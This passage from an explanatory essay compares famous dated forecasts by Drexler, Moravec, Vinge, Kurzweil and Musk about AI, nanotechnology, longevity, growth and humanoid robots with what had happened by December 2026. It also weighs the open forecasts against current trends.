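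The same formula supports the case for AI, though. A trial of a drug that halved the death rate would need only about 65 deaths, which would take five months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, partly because much better treatments would get through trials faster. Similarly, Pfizer's main Covid vaccine trial began in July 2020 and had a clear result by November, because the vaccine worked well and the disease was common. But a five-month trial can't show whether a treatment remains safe for 20 years or still works after ten.

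Some early evidence suggests that AI can help. Insilico Medicine used it to choose a target for a lung disease and design a drug. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained some lung capacity, while those on the placebo lost a little. A trial that small can't establish whether patients live longer. Amodei's argument would be much stronger if AI-designed drugs passed large trials several times as often as other drugs. A blood test that reliably predicted deaths years in advance would also help, because trials of drugs against ageing could then finish without waiting for people to die. Evidence for escape velocity itself would have to be a fall of about 8 percent a year in national death rates among the old, continuing for many years.

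## Dated forecasts compared with what happened

Kurzweil's date for longevity escape velocity is four years away, and the dates for many older forecasts about AI, nanotechnology and abundance have already passed. The table covers five well-known forecasters and gives the status of each forecast in December 2026.

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | Molecular manufacturing in "under fifty years", in Moravec's summary | 2036 | Open |
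| Drexler, 1992 | Fifteen years "would not be surprising" for large-scale uses of nanotechnology | 2007 | Missed |
| Drexler, 1994 | Plan on 10 years if you fear rivals, or 20 if you want the benefits | 2004 to 2014 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years" | 2038 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Hardware to match the brain in "cheap machines" | 2020s | Met, on Moravec's estimate of the brain |
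| Moravec, 1999 | Person-sized robots that vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage | 2010 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1999 | A freely moving machine with human intellect | 2040 | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Would "be surprised" if superhuman intelligence came outside these dates | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | US economic growth above 3.5 percent a year | From about 2002 | Missed in most years |
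| Kurzweil, 2002 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Advanced nanotechnology | 2025 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | Open |
| Musk, January 2025 | About 10,000 Optimus robots | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, late 2025 | "double-digit" economic growth in 12 to 18 months | By mid-2027 | Open |
| Musk, September 2026 | AI can do all digital work | End of 2027 | Open |
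| Musk, September 2026 | "well over a billion humanoid robots" | 2036 | Open |

Seven of the sixteen forecasts have a known outcome, and of those only Moravec's forecast about hardware came true. These are famous forecasts rather than a fair sample, so the count is a poor estimate of how often such forecasts succeed.

### Moravec's computers and Moravec's robots

In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina. He reasoned that the retina's image-processing circuits detect an edge or a movement about 10 million times a second, and that a computer needs at least 100 instructions for each detection. That comes to a billion instructions a second for 0.02 grams of tissue. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much, so he estimated its computing power at roughly 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second, a hundredth of Kurzweil's figure in *The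 Singularity Is Near*.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s. By the end of 2025, $1,000 of AI chips could do about 1.75 × 10<sup>14</sup> simple operations a second. The forecast was correct, at least if one such operation counts as an instruction, the unit Moravec used.

Robots advanced more slowly than Moravec expected. He predicted that by 2010 a robot could do simple chores with a computer running 5 billion instructions a second, which he compared to the mind of a lizard. Robot vacuum cleaners arrived by then, but human-sized robots still don't dust and take out the rubbish in ordinary homes, even though far more powerful computers have been on sale for years.

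Moravec wrote that if more computing power did not lead to human abilities, researchers would find particular skills that robots lacked even with enough power to match a whole brain. Housework now looks like one of those skills. The date for sufficiently powerful hardware was therefore a bad guide to when robots would be able to do chores. This doesn't show that brains have some special property, since robots could instead be lacking training data or better hands.

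Moravec's dates for human-level robots have not yet arrived. The opening line of *Mind Children*, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews, implies 2038. His 1999 article gives 2040 in its text but 2050 in the summary above it.

Vinge also relied on the hardware trend. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* quotes him as saying that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. According to *Technological Singularity*, a copy of the 1993 essay, he added the range of 2005 to 2030 because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. A 25-year range is much easier to get right than a single year, but unlike "thirty years from now", it has fixed dates and can turn out to be wrong.

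### Nanotechnology's receding date

Drexler was reluctant to give dates. At a Senate hearing, Al Gore asked him what nanotechnology might achieve by 2010 with generous funding. Drexler answered that he knew how to calculate how molecular machinery would behave but not how fast a research programme would progress, then added that he usually told people fifteen years would not be surprising. The American newspaper Creative Loafing places the testimony a few months before Gore became vice-president, which would make it 1992.

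Drexler's 1994 figures were also closer to planning advice than to a forecast. The Foresight Institute says he considered 20 years a cautious assumption for someone counting on the benefits of nanotechnology, and 10 years a cautious assumption for someone worried that a competitor would get it first. Both periods ended without a nanofactory. Moravec, reviewing *Engines of Creation*, reported Drexler's earliest estimate as less than fifty years, which leaves ten years to run. MIT Technology Review summarises the same estimate as "a few decades".

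Other people's forecasts have also moved later. In 2004 *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* suggested 2015 to 2019 for the first assembler. In 2005 Kurzweil gave 2025 as the date for advanced nanotechnology and expected nanotech-based manufacturing to be in widespread use by the late 2020s. In 2013 the science historian James Burke predicted that everyone would have a self-copying "nano-fabricator" by 2042. The expected wait grew from 15 years in 1992 to 20 in 2005 and 29 in 2013. The Foresight Institute itself asked in 2018 whether the technology would always appear to be about 20 years away.

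In December 2026 the largest structure in the Canadian carbon-placing experiments contained 18 atoms. That is progress since 1992, but nobody can use it to forecast a date without knowing how many problems remain.

### Four scores for one forecaster

Kurzweil has made more checkable predictions than the others. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and several groups have scored its predictions for 2009 and 2019.

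| Who judged | Year described | Predictions | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86 percent | 12 percent | 2 percent |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42 percent | 12 percent | 46 percent |
| A second group of volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30 percent | 13 percent | 57 percent |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24 percent | 10 percent | 65 percent |

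The first row comes from *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), in which Kurzweil rated 115 of his predictions correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Stuart Armstrong reported the other three assessments and organised the first and third of them. For the first, described in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he asked volunteers to rate each prediction on a five-point scale from true to false. Malo Bourgon set up the second separately on Youtopia, a volunteering website. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 and collected 3,078 ratings.

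Much of the gap between Kurzweil's assessment and the volunteers' comes from his generous readings of vague words. He had predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and counted this as correct partly because people carried iPods and phones in their pockets. He also cited a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. Another prediction was that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to that number, he counted the printer on a desk and the separate processors inside each device.

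Lateness accounts for some of the rest. Kurzweil called a prediction essentially correct if it was likely to come true within a year or two, because the book had made predictions by decade. For example, he had expected a supercomputer to perform 20 quadrillion operations a second in 2009, and IBM planned to start one that fast in 2012. Three years is a small error for a ten-year forecast, but Kurzweil also writes that he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing, so by his own standard lateness should count against a prediction.

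The success rate also depends on how the predictions are divided and graded. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. This is one miss and one easy hit if counted as two predictions, but simply false if counted as one. Someone who rescored some of the predictions and required every part to be right put Kurzweil's success rate at 10 to 20 percent. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* also found the predictions difficult to score. In an earlier self-assessment, Kurzweil had divided them into 108 and counted 102 as correct.

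Kurzweil's claim of 86 percent is hard to believe, because Armstrong's nine volunteers worked separately and so are less likely to share one person's bias, and the second group was even harsher. The volunteers may still have judged Kurzweil less charitably than he judged himself, and they could have been wrong about the facts, particularly about new products they had never seen.

It's less clear whether 30 or 42 percent is a good score. Armstrong called it much better than chance, but when readers asked what chance would be, he conceded that there was no decent way to work it out. The instructions told assessors to count trivial predictions as true. *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* gives the example "Computers will get faster", and *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* gives "People will breath oxygen". The best-scoring prediction for 2019 was that a human underclass would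 still be an issue. The next best, that people would use near-unbreakable encryption and privacy would still be a major problem, was harder to foresee.

Many of the predictions also depend on each other. If chips improve on schedule, separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and phones may all come true together, so the 172 predictions amount to far fewer than 172 independent tests. Luck also affects the results. The two predictions that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely were false in 2019 but came true a few months later because of the pandemic.

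### Software, gadgets and groceries

A commenter on Armstrong's first assessment noticed that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, but that his predictions about software were much better. Phones got speech recognition and translation several years later than he predicted, while the carbon nanotube chips he predicted did not appear. In the 2019 assessment, five predictions received the lowest possible score from everyone who rated them. All five were about virtual reality, such as convincing artificial touch and three-dimensional phone calls.

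Medicine did worse. The 1999 book expected life expectancy to be over 100 by 2019, but in the United States it was 78.8 years.

The economic predictions are the most relevant to abundance. The New Atlantis quotes Kurzweil's forecast that by 2009 better computers would have brought continued economic expansion and falling prices outside the computer industry. But 2009 was a year of deep recession. US consumer prices did fall slightly that year, mainly because fuel had become cheaper.

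Over the longer period from 1999 to 2025, US consumer prices rose by a little over 90 percent. Food prices roughly doubled, and housing and medical care costs more than doubled. The official price index for televisions, which adjusts for improvements in quality, fell by over 95 percent. Advances in computing made some products much cheaper, but did little to lower the cost of food, housing and medical care, which take up most of a poor family's budget.

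Food and housing also have costs that better software doesn't remove by itself. Kurzweil expects vertical farms, which grow crops indoors under artificial light, to make food cheap. But they have to pay for light that a field gets free, and of the leading American companies, Bowery closed in 2024 and Plenty went bankrupt in 2025. Builders can print the walls of a house, but the buyer still has to pay for land, plumbing, wiring and a permit.

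The Foundation for American Innovation tested Kurzweil's clearest forecast about growth. In January 2001 he wrote that the economy could grow faster than the 3.5 percent a year that policymakers treated as the safe limit, and that long-term growth would accelerate. The Foundation takes this to mean growth of at least 3.5 percent a year from about 2002. Between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

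Kurzweil didn't name a starting year, so the test is a little stricter than his wording. But growth never accelerated in those 23 years, which counts against any reasonable reading of his forecast. He also expected recessions to be shallow and short, but the worst since the 1930s began about seven years later. Reprints of the essay left out the paragraph about 3.5 percent. Kurzweil's point about uncounted free digital services may account for some of the missing growth.

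Musk's forecast of double-digit growth is harder to dismiss because its deadline is mid-2027. The Foundation fitted a simple statistical model to US growth since late 2020 and projected it to the end of 2027. A quarter with 10 percent annualised growth would fall outside the model's 99 percent prediction range and would be good evidence of a change, whereas 5 percent would not be, since ordinary booms can produce it. The range is rough because the model uses only about 20 quarters of data, some of them distorted by the pandemic.

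### Human-level AI by 2029

The 2029 forecast has held up much better. Kurzweil stated it precisely in a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor in 2002. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the Turing test by 2029, which means that judges who exchange typed messages with it and with people can't reliably tell which is which. Under the bet's demanding rules, three judges each interview every candidate for two hours.

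AI has already passed easier versions of the test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported an experiment in which people chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character. They took the AI for the human 73 percent of the time. Two hours with a determined expert would be much harder, but AI looks close enough to pass that test within three years.

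An AI could pass for a person without being able to do a person's job, so the bet is a weak test of the wider claim. A more useful definition of human-level AI is a system that can do any work a skilled professional does at a computer, at least as well and with no more supervision. Whether human-level AI has arrived depends on the definition. The Foundation for American Innovation reported in January 2026 that some of its own scholars thought general AI had already arrived under looser definitions, but that a fully reliable remote worker was still some way off.

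AI did not meet the professional's standard in December 2026. It was already better than most experts at many tasks with checkable answers, but in METR's and Epoch AI's tests it still struggled to design useful evaluations and invent new training methods.

The trend favours Kurzweil, though. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours to about 17 years of full-time work by the end of 2029. At half that pace, it would still reach nearly six months. Both figures apply only to tasks that a computer can mark, so AI might still be unable to do other work. Human-level AI by 2029 is plausible on this evidence, but far from certain.

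Surveys give later dates, which depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, they gave the same probability for 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the dates should be similar. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no firm view.

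More recent panels expect faster progress. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began polling more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry experts and policy specialists. On average, they gave about a 23 percent chance to a rapid-progress scenario in which AI could do years of research in days or weeks by the end of 2030. In January 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation cited a forecast of strong general AI in 2033, from the forecasting website Metaculus, and one of fully automated programmers by 2031, from the AI Futures Model.

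In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. He changed his forecast mainly because AI had progressed so quickly in mathematics. That progress is weaker evidence about fields such as medicine or management, where answers are harder to check.

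The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040, which is still seven decades earlier than the survey's answer about occupations.

### A billion humanoids by 2036

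Musk's forecasts about robots are more extreme and can be compared with production figures. Gomez (2026), in *Elon Musk says robots could outnumber humans*, reports that Musk told a G20 meeting in North Carolina on 1 September 2026 that there would be well over a billion humanoid robots in ten years. He expected them to be more productive than all humans combined. 杨, in *马斯克：AI或令全球经济增长20%-30%，未来十年人形机器人将达10亿台*, adds that Musk expected AI to make the world economy 20 to 30 percent larger and to be able to do all digital work by the end of 2027.

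Musk's record on production targets is poor. In 2019 he said that Tesla would have over a million self-driving taxis on the road the following year, but its first service, a small one, opened in 2025. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk*, recalls that in January 2025 he expected Tesla to build about 10,000 of its Optimus humanoids that year. He also said at the time that the company would probably miss 10,000 but make several thousand. Tesla doesn't publish its Optimus output, but the research firm Omdia estimated that it shipped about 150.

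Omdia estimated that all companies together shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, and other estimates went as high as 18,000. Most came from Chinese companies. Ordinary industrial robots, which are mainly fixed arms, are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics counted 4.66 million in use at the end of 2024, and factories installed 542,000 that year. A billion humanoids would be over 200 times the number of industrial robots in use at that time.

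Nobody has an exact count of humanoids in September 2026, so the table shows the growth needed from several starting points.

| Humanoids in September 2026 | Growth needed per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 195 percent | 7.7 months |
| 50,000 | 169 percent | 8.4 months |
| 100,000 | 151 percent | 9.0 months |
| 200,000 | 134 percent | 9.8 months |

Whatever the starting number, the number of robots has to grow about two- to threefold each year for ten years. Humanoid shipments have recently grown faster than that, but growing from thousands is much easier than growing from hundreds of millions. If growth were steady, companies would have to make around 600 million robots in the tenth year, more than six times the number of motor vehicles the world now makes in a year.

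Binder's model projects more than 20 million working robots after about four years, which Denain and Rivière's production estimates broadly support. But going from 20 million in 2030 to a billion in 2036 would require the number to double about every 13 months, close to Binder's fastest rates for an economy in which machines do all the work. For Musk's forecast to come true, an industrial explosion would therefore have to be well under way by about 2030.

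This growth also needs buyers, and a company will order millions of robots only if they do useful work. Production missed the target of 10,000 before demand for a finished product became the problem. The growth is physically possible, but Musk's date assumes that engineers will solve the problems with the robots' hands, reliability and software almost at once.

### Using old forecasts to judge open ones

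Some readers of Armstrong's assessments suggested that Kurzweil is basically right but ten years early, which would move human-level AI from 2029 to 2039 and the Singularity from 2045 to 2055. Others suggested that everything takes twice as long as he expects. His 1999 forecast of human-level AI would then come true in 2059, and his 2005 forecast of the Singularity in 2085.

No single correction fits all the forecasts. AI looks likely to reach the level forecast for 2029 before either corrected date, while nanotechnology was nowhere near Kurzweil's description by 2025. His successful software forecasts are therefore little help in judging his dates for nanobots or cheap housing. A better guide is how past forecasts in the same field turned out, and whether the forecaster had measured the thing that was supposed to change. Moravec had decades of data on the price of computing and got the hardware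 right, but nobody had similar data on progress towards an assembler.

Even within a field, a long run of failures can end. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) starts with the Dartmouth conference of 1956, whose organisers thought ten scientists could make a significant advance towards thinking machines in one summer. By 1999 AI had more than four decades of failed forecasts behind it. Anyone who judged the 2029 forecast by that record alone would have dismissed it and missed the effect of cheaper computing on neural networks.

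Sceptics' forecasts need the same scrutiny. Aaronson guessed in 2008 that human-level AI would take centuries or more, which now looks much further from the truth than Kurzweil's forecast of 2029. Smalley's view that assemblers would never exist has not been disproved, but it has no deadline, so it can never be confirmed. Critics who doubted only Drexler's dates were right about 2007 and 2014, but those results fit an assembler in 2040 as well as they fit none at all.
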